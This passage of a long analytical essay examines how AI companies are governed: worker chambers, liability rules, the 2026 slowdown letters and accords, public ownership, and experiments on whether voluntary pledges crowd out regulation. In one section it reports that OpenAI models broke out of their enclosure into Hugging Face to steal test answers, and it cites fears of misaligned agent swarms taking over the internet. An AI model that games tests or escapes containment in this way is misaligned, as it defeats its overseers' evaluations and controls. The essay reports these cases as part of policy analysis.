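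Better goals would still need somebody willing to enforce them. If only shareholders can sue, a company that misses its target for safe working conditions is unlikely to be sued as long as its profits are good. California's agreement with OpenAI suggests one solution. Under it, a public official meets regularly with the company and can settle disputes in court. A legislature could give an official similar powers over every AI company above a certain size, including those that were never charities.

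Reform advocates can also reply that critics treat very different arrangements as one. The phrase "benefit humanity" in a certificate of incorporation states a purpose, while a share that lets a nonprofit appoint the whole board moves power, as Gorz and Akbar want reforms to do. Marquis's complaints about vague language apply mostly to stated purposes. They do not address the main weakness of OpenAI's and Anthropic's additional controls, which is that power has moved to a small group close to the company.

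As with any reform that works, though, a trust that really can replace directors may protect private ownership better than a slogan does.

### Giving power to workers, courts and the public

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) argues that employees should share control of AI companies. Outside regulators, in Ferreras's view, always know less than the industry, so they either stifle useful work or let the companies steer them. Employees know about dangers early but have no vote, a system Ferreras compares to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons. Ferreras proposes adding a second chamber, elected by workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and each could veto major strategic decisions.

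This goes well beyond worker representation in large German companies, where workers can elect half of the supervisory board but shareholders choose the chair, who has the deciding vote. Ferreras also thinks there is a valid case for abolishing shareholders in some industries but considers abolition unrealistic for now, so the second chamber could serve as a step towards structural change.

OpenAI's employees weakened the case for this proposal in 2023, when they used their power to bring back the chief executive whom a board with a public mission had dismissed. A workers' chamber would probably have done the same, and more quickly. Ferreras can point to the AI workers who signed an open letter in 2024 saying that their companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept workers from speaking out. Employees disagree among themselves, and a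 secret vote with legal protection might give the worried ones more influence than a public petition does. But a chamber of engineers would still be a poor substitute for giving a say to the people the company's products affect.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, puts outside regulation first. He compares companies to footballers, who all start committing fouls when the referee is weak. He argues that, at first, a company whose AI injures someone should have to pay even if the victim can't prove the company was careless, and that a company should never be excused because it didn't understand its own system. He wants courts to look through shell companies until they find an owner able to pay. He would also require a supermajority of shareholders to approve companies' political spending and forbid companies to give to partisan committees, so that they have less power to weaken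 the rules.

Strine's proposals for governance inside the company are more cautious than Ferreras's. Each board would have a committee responsible for the legal and ethical risks of the company's main business, and the committee that sets executives' pay would become a "workforce committee" that listens to employees but gives them no veto. But Strine's liability rule would let injured people bring claims themselves, which benefit corporation law does not.

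Cohen and Suzor are concerned with everyone outside the company. They note that AI companies already consult the public. For example, Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. But the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so it can take credit for listening without giving up any control. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public also needs ways to contest decisions, and they set out three conditions:

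- People must be able to organise. Groups of users could, for example, form cooperatives that bargain over how AI companies use their data, and complain collectively instead of one at a time.
- Power must be divided among many people who can check each other, such as auditors, engineers with professional duties and government customers. Those inside the company need protection from dismissal.
- The public must have information that doesn't come from the company.

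They use "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, to illustrate the value of having several channels. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, lawsuits and official inquiries together exposed the scheme, though none was in charge.

This proposal suits the problem of 2023 better than a stronger board would, because it doesn't depend on one body winning a confrontation. It is also the vaguest of the three, and a company may find it easier to ignore ten weak critics than to defy one regulator that can block a product. All three proposals leave AI companies in private hands, but Ferreras's chamber and the cooperatives would create organisations that could later campaign for public or worker ownership, which Strine's liability rule wouldn't do by itself.

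### Evidence that a form constrains a company

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, quoted by ABC News, says the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Outsiders can learn little about a legal form from good conduct that is also profitable, since an ordinary company would have behaved the same way. The most useful evidence would be a case where directors blocked something profitable, managers or investors objected, the decision stood, and the directors kept their seats.

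OpenAI has produced some evidence of this kind. Kolter testified in 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. Kolter also said that nobody had resisted. The company may accept the committee's authority, or the delays may have been short and inexpensive. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long the delays lasted, what they cost and whether managers had already planned to wait. They learned of the two requests from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, not from a company report. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish when the committee uses its powers, which decisions count as "safety and security", and how much staff and money the committee has.

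It would also help to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with ordinary companies such as Google and Meta, which have no such trust or foundation. If Google and Meta delay risky models about as often, competition, law or the managers' own caution probably explains the delays better than legal form does.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected before Anthropic's IPO that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Now that the founders hold most of the general votes, it would be stronger evidence of the trust's power if the directors it chose overruled the founders on a major release and the founders and employees left the trust's powers intact.

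## Whether private ownership is the cause: slowdown rules and public ownership

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust can each restrain only one company. If AI does harm because companies race one another, or because the technology is hard to control, even an ideal board would leave most of the problem unsolved. Premise 1 is that the harms come mainly from capitalist structures. Two disputes in 2026 tested this premise, one over whether governments should slow AI development and the other over whether they should own the companies.

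### Three views of the cause

In February 2026 O'Neill and colleagues called the ownership-and-profit view the "economic alignment problem". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what people intend. O'Neill and colleagues think the economy needs aligning first, because AI built in an economy that pursues endless growth will serve growth too. They compare the problem to climate change. Renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, so they think the obstacle is economic and political interests, not missing technology. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* makes a similar case about work, describing the industry as "fundamentally incentivized to hurt the interests of working people".

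O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing about AI than about the economy. They write that a growth economy would train an advanced AI to pursue exponential growth, and that such a system might come to see people as resources. But developers train models to predict text and then reward answers that people or automated tests rate highly. They don't reward models for raising GDP. Commercial motives do affect what developers reward, which can include flattery, but the paper's worst case requires a much closer link between those motives and training.

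Some of the remedies O'Neill and colleagues propose don't depend on ownership either. They want systems that aim for "enough" on several measures instead of maximising one, and they prefer specialised tools to agents that act on their own. A private company could build such systems, and a state laboratory could decide not to. O'Neill and colleagues could answer that private companies won't build them, because customers pay for agents.

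Many AI safety researchers think the main danger comes from the technology. A capable system trained to reach a goal may do so in ways its makers never intended, whoever employs them. The Hugging Face incident is a good test of this view. Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. No customer wanted this, and it earned OpenAI nothing. A public laboratory that trained a model to score highly on the same test could have produced the same behaviour.

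But the incident also depended on a weak enclosure and on staff who let the test continue. A public laboratory might have been more careful if it had been in less of a hurry. The incident may therefore have had both a technical and an economic cause, and removing either could have prevented it. In cases like this, it is more useful to ask which cause is easier to remove than which was the main one.

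The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take a mixed view in the Schneier on Security essay, considering the problems one by one. For example, making a model use less electricity is an engineering task, but companies choose to retrain the largest models constantly and to run AI on every web search. Schneier and Sanders quote the writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism", but insist that society can make its technological and economic choices separately.

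Schneier and Sanders oppose slowing AI down, and think China's open models make any pledge to do so futile. They prefer taxes, antitrust enforcement and wider corporate duties. They also offer China's smaller, cheaper models as evidence that a different economic system produces different technology. This evidence is weak because, as they mention, the United States restricts China's access to the best chips. A developer short of chips has good reason to build smaller, cheaper models under any economic system.

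| View of the cause | What a slowdown would do | What public ownership would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and profit | Delay the harm | Remove the cause, if the purpose changes too |
| The technology itself | Give researchers time to make systems safer | Little, unless public laboratories are more careful |
| A separable mix | Little for jobs, energy or the sharing of gains | Help with those, but not with technical faults |

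### Two open letters

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The signatories argued that open weights let hospitals, farms and small businesses use AI without depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps the gains from ending up "in a few hands". They admitted that nobody can recall a released model, but said that people defending against AI cyberattacks need capable models too. They asked the government to fund shared data and testing tools, widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions".

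Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not join, and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The letter defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique. Nvidia and Anthropic both took the position that suited their business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to models that a rival could copy.

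On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a different letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worried that AI might soon design its own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

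### Why a company won't slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below show what each gets, with Company A's payoff first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
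| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed down.

A government can change this without owning either company. If it fines a company 2 for racing, A gets only 2 by racing when B slows down, and −1 when B races. A now does better by slowing down, whatever B does.

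A single owner of both companies would also slow down, because the joint payoff is 6 if both slow down, 4 if one races and 2 if both race. This is true whether the owner is a state or a private monopolist. But turning each company into a separate worker cooperative would not change these payoffs unless the workers cared less about winning than shareholders do, and OpenAI's staff gave little sign in 2023 that they did.

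In this example the harm comes from competition, one of the four arrangements that make up the capitalist structure, and a rule can remove it while leaving the other three in place. If the real race is similar, it supports the weak reading of premise 1, that capitalist structures cause some of the harm. It also counts against the strong version of the legitimation objection, because a slowdown rule would do more good (*G* would be larger) and leave less for structural change to fix (*V* would be smaller).

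### Amodei's proposals

"Pacing the Frontier" left open how a slowdown would work. In September, Amodei (2026) published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He accepted that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". He argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

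Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
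- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody could verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

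Amodei believes that a careful company can improve its rivals by competing with them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can counteract the race, so competition is not only a cause of harm. But his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

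The training delay is some evidence that a privately owned company will give up time for safety. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic could absorb it more easily than a struggling competitor could.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows everyone equally would keep the leader ahead. It might still prevent a disaster, but the public has a reason to want someone other than the leader to write it.

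### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

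A voluntary promise does not change the payoffs in the table above, because a company that breaks it pays no fine, though the company may lose some reputation and the government may respond with a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

In the same report, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stresses the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Companies are rarely this open about seeking legitimacy. But public confidence that Meta's models work would address only doubts about their performance, not the question of who should own them.

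### Whether the letters protect corporate power

*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) applies something close to the legitimation objection to both July letters. Tim Scott thinks the letters only appear to conflict, because they concern different levels of the industry. The open-weights signatories want cheap, adaptable models throughout the economy. The pacing signatories want government-backed management of the most powerful models, which could make the companies that build them indispensable to writing the rules. Together, the two proposals would put AI everywhere while leaving a few owners in control of it.

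Neither letter mentions who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it. An organisation can download an open-weight model but still needs chips and data centres to run it at scale. Nvidia leads the chip market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud computing market. Scott notes that all four signed the open-weights letter. Neither proposal would give a say to the workers who label data and moderate content, many of them in poorer countries, although testing and monitoring AI would create more of this work.

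The overlap between the two camps supports Scott's reading. Google, Meta and OpenAI backed open weights, while some of their employees and executives signed the pacing letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides, and he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. A company can profit both from AI spreading widely and from tight control of the best models.

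Still, leaving out the question of ownership doesn't answer it, just as petitioning for a fire code doesn't imply a view on who should own the buildings. Scott's argument depends on the narrowing described earlier, and there was little sign of it in 2026, when the debate about public ownership continued after the letters.

Scott also lists harms that he thinks talk of future catastrophe obscures, including US immigration officers' use of facial recognition, Palantir's part in detention and deportation, and a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify possible targets. Private companies supply much of the technology, but in each case the government uses it. Scott sees this as an alliance between business and the state. If so, the examples are a reason to be wary of giving the companies to that state as a solution.

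Scott concedes that coordinated restraint may be necessary, and that nobody can fully retrieve or repair a model once its weights are in circulation. The second point would be just as true of a model released by a cooperative. He also asks good practical questions about a slowdown: who would decide when it starts, what would trigger it, and what would stop the largest companies from demanding tests that only they could afford. Legislators could address the last problem by applying the expensive requirements only to developers above a certain size.

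### Whether safety warnings serve the companies

Other critics go further than Scott, claiming that the companies benefit from the fear. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix call the alarm "sophisticated marketing hype", since a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. They think company leaders and investors are the main people spreading it. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) accuses the same leaders of seeking rules that suit them.

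The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He divides the accusation into three stories: that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. He thinks all three are clearly false.

Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. O'Neill and colleagues report that a 2023 survey put the share at 38%. He also points to people who left AI companies to warn about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

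Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was talking about AI risk before he had an AI business to protect. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was already discussing the risk that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in 2026 give him some support. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which no sensible company would seek as marketing.

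This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere, but it doesn't settle whether they help the companies. Even sincere warnings can attract investors, and the proposals that come with them can favour large firms. Scott grants that many of the pacing signatories may be sincere, and says that the connection between the letters "requires no secret agreement".

Alexander's evidence also doesn't show that ownership is irrelevant. The survey measured how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was, not what they thought would cause it, and a researcher could expect one because companies are racing for profit. One of Alexander's own examples fits premise 1 fairly well. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president,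 Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. OpenAI was still a nonprofit then, so the wish to win predated its shareholders.

### Calls for public ownership

If AI companies can't be trusted to set their own pace, one response is for the state to take them over. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman, a longstanding critic of American national security policy, called for nationalising them. Some Republicans are interested in the government taking stakes in them. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, opposes the idea. Free-market critics of state ownership usually argue that officials protect failing projects, favour their allies and have too little reason to serve customers.

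A government stake can change very little about a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel kept competing and selling chips for profit, and the government gained a financial interest in its success.

Even majority state ownership may preserve production for profit. The Norwegian state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, which trades on the stock market and competes with private oil companies. Norwegians receive much of the money, and Equinor still produces oil. Nationalising an AI company and running it the same way would end private ownership and most of investors' control, but it would keep the profit motive and the competition.

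Such a company might also be more widely accepted than a private one, because the government would be endorsing it and people who disliked its products could be told that they already owned it. The legitimation objection can therefore apply to nationalisation too, as the World Socialist Web Site's attack on the Sanders bill illustrates. A critic who rejects audits because they make private AI look acceptable should be equally suspicious of a state-owned company that behaves like a private one.

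O'Neill and colleagues try to avoid this by changing the purpose along with the owner. They would separate AI research from the profit motive and have citizens' assemblies and other public bodies help direct it. They also suggest that advanced AI could make a planned economy workable. An old objection to socialism is that no planner can process enough information to decide what everyone needs, and they think a sufficiently capable AI might manage it. But people would have to be able to trust this AI with the economy, so the plan would first require solving the alignment problem, which they acknowledge nobody has done.

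Socialists also disagree about what system they want to replace. Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, argued in his 2023 book *Technofeudalism* that the big technology companies have moved beyond capitalism and live mainly on rent from people who depend on their platforms, as feudal lords lived on rent from land. Evgeny Morozov had already criticised theories of this kind, arguing that these companies still invest and compete as capitalists do. If Varoufakis is right, regulators who promote competition between AI companies may miss the source of the companies' power, which is control of something that everyone has to use. On Morozov's view, the four arrangements set out at the start are still the ones to examine.

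Morozov has also questioned whether new owners would be enough. His 2024 essay *The AI We Deserve* traced the field's preoccupation with efficiency and fixed goals partly to public funding from the military during the Cold War. A state that took over today's laboratories might keep building the same kind of AI because it wanted the same things from it.

A lot therefore depends on who controls the state. Scott describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only models that fit the Trump administration's definitions of truth and neutrality. A government that owned the companies could impose such definitions on every user. A public institution that ministers can't easily command would be a safer owner, and Switzerland's universities and research funders built Apertus in roughly this way. But Apertus is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so it is little evidence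 of how a public body would behave if it were competing to build the most powerful AI.

### Racing between states

If the US government owned every American AI laboratory, it could end the race among them, as the single owner could in the earlier example. The same table would then describe the United States and China, and no government above them could impose a fine.

O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks letting a start-up develop superintelligence is as insane as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. The comparison supports state control of a dangerous project, but it gives little reason to expect that states wouldn't race each other. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons programmes, and each built tens of thousands of warheads without pressure from shareholders.

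Inspections did more than public ownership to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union. From the late 1980s the two governments signed treaties that cut their nuclear arsenals and let each side inspect the other's sites. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. States owned the programmes in both cases, so ownership can't explain why the nuclear treaties held up better than the biological weapons ban.

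Public ownership might make inspections easier to arrange, since a government could admit inspectors to its own laboratories without a company's permission. But it might also make them harder, because state laboratories would probably do more military work and have more to hide. A government can also stop a company it doesn't own. Nolan reports that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, in the same period as the suspension of Anthropic's models, though they had few published rules to act on. Amodei's embedded evaluators could be useful whoever owned the laboratories, if the other country accepted them as independent.

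O'Neill and colleagues also propose an international laboratory modelled on CERN, which would deal with the race more directly by giving rival countries a single shared project. But the United States and China would both have to join and give up their separate programmes. In September 2026 they only took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

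## Whether modest reforms reduce support for larger ones

According to premise 4, people who have come to accept private ownership will do less to replace it. Researchers can't compare the AI industry's history with and without ethics boards and audits, but they can test a smaller version of the claim. They tell some randomly chosen people about a modest measure, tell others nothing, and ask everyone about a stronger measure. If those who heard about the modest measure support the stronger one less, the modest measure has *crowded out* some of that support. Most of these experiments are about the environment, and they usually compare companies' voluntary promises with laws.

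### Shallow promises by a whole industry

Bebchuk and Tallarita warned in 2020 that promises to stakeholders would weaken the demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz had already tested a similar idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), which asked whether companies can prevent strict laws by restraining themselves a little. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that call for environmental laws. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes and then gave their views on much stricter regulation, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

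Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less eager for strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

A programme's depth is how much each company promises, and its breadth is how many companies take part. Suppose ten companies each release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a shallow promise cuts a company's pollution by 10% and a deep one by 60%.

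| Pollution left, in tonnes | One company joins | All ten join |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow promise | 990 | 900 |
| Deep promise | 940 | 400 |

Companies that want to avoid a law have good reason to choose the promise of a small cut that everyone joins, because it costs each of them little and gives no rival an advantage. But if that promise persuades people to give up on a law that would have forced all ten companies to make the deep cut, pollution ends up at 900 tonnes instead of 400.

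Breadth probably matters because a promise by one company clearly leaves others for a law to regulate. Once every company has joined, the problem can look solved even if none has promised much. Malhotra and colleagues recognised that needing breadth also makes the strategy fragile, because a few companies can undermine it for the rest by refusing to join.

The results for activists and officials are more worrying for reformers than the results for voters, because activists organise the campaigns and officials draft the rules. A voter who loses interest in a ban may never have planned to do anything about it.

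### Promises by a single company

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, got a different answer from two studies of practices that some companies had adopted voluntarily and legislators could make compulsory, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Hearing that a company had changed its practice could increase people's support for a law requiring the change, although the effect depended on their politics.

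Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, call the earlier results "contradictory". ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for this kind of corporate effort. They describe the increase in support for regulation found in earlier work as moderate and concentrated among conservatives. A conservative who expects environmental laws to ruin businesses may worry less after a large company has adopted the practice a law would require and survived.

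Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to represent the US population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and others didn't. Participants also read either that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle-deposit law, that it opposed the law, or nothing about its position. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law, meaning any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

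The pledges made participants think Coca-Cola was more moral and more credible, but participants still wanted the same law, and the company became no better at persuading them for or against it. So premise 4 does not obviously follow from premise 3.

The researchers designed the second experiment so that opinions should have been easy to change. It concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Few people have firm views about these insecticides, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on this issue. Participants read real material about Walmart's efforts to deal with the problem, with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make it more believable. Everyone also saw arguments against regulation, so that people who wanted to oppose it would have a respectable reason.

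Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups, and by about 5 points when they compared answers from the same people. The 3-point rise is about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally differ), which is small enough that few politicians would notice it.

Participants' other answers suggest why reading about Walmart's efforts had so little effect on support for regulation. People who read about them thought the company was less likely to fight a law, and those who thought this tended to support regulation more. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, a belief that tended to go with less support. Because these two effects work against each other, a promise can change how people think about a problem without much changing what they want the government to do.

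This could also explain why earlier researchers disagreed. A promise by one company may raise support for a rule by showing that it is feasible while leaving plenty of companies for it to cover, but a promise by the whole industry may lower support by making the problem look solved. The type of law probably also matters. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already started doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. Someone could reasonably decide that a cage-free egg law is now practical and that a total ban on plastic packaging is now unnecessary.

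Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of an industry-wide promise, and their result doesn't fit this explanation well. They found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who correctly understood what they read, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, which was only marginally significant. The repeat wasn't exact, because they compared each person's answers with that person's other answers. Still, the result is a reason to think that crowding out among ordinary voters is small even when a whole industry joins. They didn't repeat the test on activists or officials.

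### Whether exposing greenwashing restores demand for regulation

If a shallow promise weakens demand for a law, exposing the promise as shallow should restore that demand. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss people of voting age, who answered questions about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, another read about the voluntary steps companies were taking, and the third read about the same steps and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article about shops said that paper packaging was no better for the environment than plastic and that shops were selling customers "a clear conscience".

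The accusation clearly damaged people's opinion of the companies. On a seven-point scale, those who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective than those who read the neutral text. They also agreed 0.48 points more strongly that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest.

But their views on policy barely changed. Compared with the neutral text, the accusation had no significant effect on support for compulsory reporting by companies or for laws to reduce the environmental damage directly. Compared with the text about voluntary steps, it raised support for compulsory reporting by 0.16 points, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

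Coca-Cola's pledges improved its reputation without changing support for a law. Criticism here damaged companies' reputations, but it also had little or no effect on support for regulation. People seem to keep their opinion of a company fairly separate from their opinion of what the government should do about it. Critics who expect ethics washing to protect an AI company from regulation, and exposing it to lead to regulation, may be overestimating both effects.

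The experiment is a weaker test of restoring support than it looks, because the text about voluntary steps hadn't significantly reduced average support for either policy. Support for a law on plastic also had less room to rise, since it was already 5.1 out of 7 in the group that read the neutral text.

Some groups responded differently from the average. People on the left and people who cared most about the environment supported regulation less after reading about the companies' voluntary steps, and the accusation only brought them back to roughly where they had started. People on the right became more supportive of regulation after reading the accusation. Kolcava treats these patterns as exploratory, because researchers can't randomly assign a person's politics. Still, the first pattern should concern anyone who wants structural change, since the people most likely to campaign for it are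 usually on the left.

In the version about shops, the accusation also led people to hold consumers more responsible for the problem, by 0.42 points. Kolcava suggests that people who feel they should make up for a company's failings by shopping differently may feel less need for a law. Similarly, news of a careless AI company could lead people to switch chatbots instead of asking for new rules.

Kolcava concludes that shifts in public opinion are unlikely to make companies strengthen their voluntary promises, and recommends that governments set ambitious targets with deadlines and provide for binding rules if companies miss them. The next step would then be agreed in advance and wouldn't depend on people becoming angry again.

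### A cheap policy beside a costly one

The clearest evidence of crowding out concerns two government policies, rather than a company's promise and a law. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much. Their nudge automatically enrolled households in a renewable energy plan and let them opt out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

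In the first experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when it was the only policy they could choose. When they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. Support for the tax fell even though choosing the nudge didn't prevent anyone from choosing the tax as well.

| Who took part | Nudge | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
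|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Renewable energy | 70% | 55% |
| 402 people online, told the tax would be costly | Renewable energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, told the tax would be costly | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 321 former students of a public policy school | Renewable energy | 76% | 59% |

The retirement nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. Support for the tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem. In the last row, half the former students decided on the tax before hearing about the nudge, and the other half decided on the nudge first. Many of the school's former students had worked on public policy, so expertise offers only limited protection against this effect.

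In a larger repeat of the first experiment, support for the tax fell from 72% to 63%, and in a version that stressed its cost, support fell from 46% to 38%, but neither fall was quite statistically significant. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly twice the size of the Walmart effect and in the opposite direction.

Participants seem to have hoped that the nudge would solve the problem without the expense. They generally rated it at least as effective as the tax, although the researchers considered the tax far more powerful. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, compared with 60% among people who heard about the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge was similar in the two groups,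 at 79% with the information and 82% without it.

This result is encouraging for reformers, who could describe a modest measure honestly without making it much less popular. The Swiss accusation had no comparable effect, perhaps because it attacked the companies' motives and didn't say how much of the problem their measures would leave unsolved. An AI researcher who proposes an ethics checklist might therefore do more good by saying what the checklist can't fix than by criticising the companies that adopt it.

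The experiment also supports only limited conclusions about AI companies. A carbon tax makes households pay more, so people had an obvious reason to prefer a cheaper policy. A law requiring outside audits of AI models costs most voters nothing they would notice, so they have less reason to look for an alternative.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

Stronger demands could also help modest ones, because an audit law might look sensible beside a call to expropriate the AI companies. Researchers who study protest movements call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*, and they disagree about whether it makes the moderates look reasonable or discredits the whole movement.

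Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether one group's demands and tactics affect support for another, moderate group. They ran two experiments, one about animal rights and the other about the climate, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches and public teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

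In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 out of 100 when the first group used radical tactics. Willingness to attend an event or sign a petition for the moderate group rose by about the same amount. But radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. These results give little reason to expect that calls for public ownership will make milder AI laws more popular, unless the people making those calls also use radical tactics.

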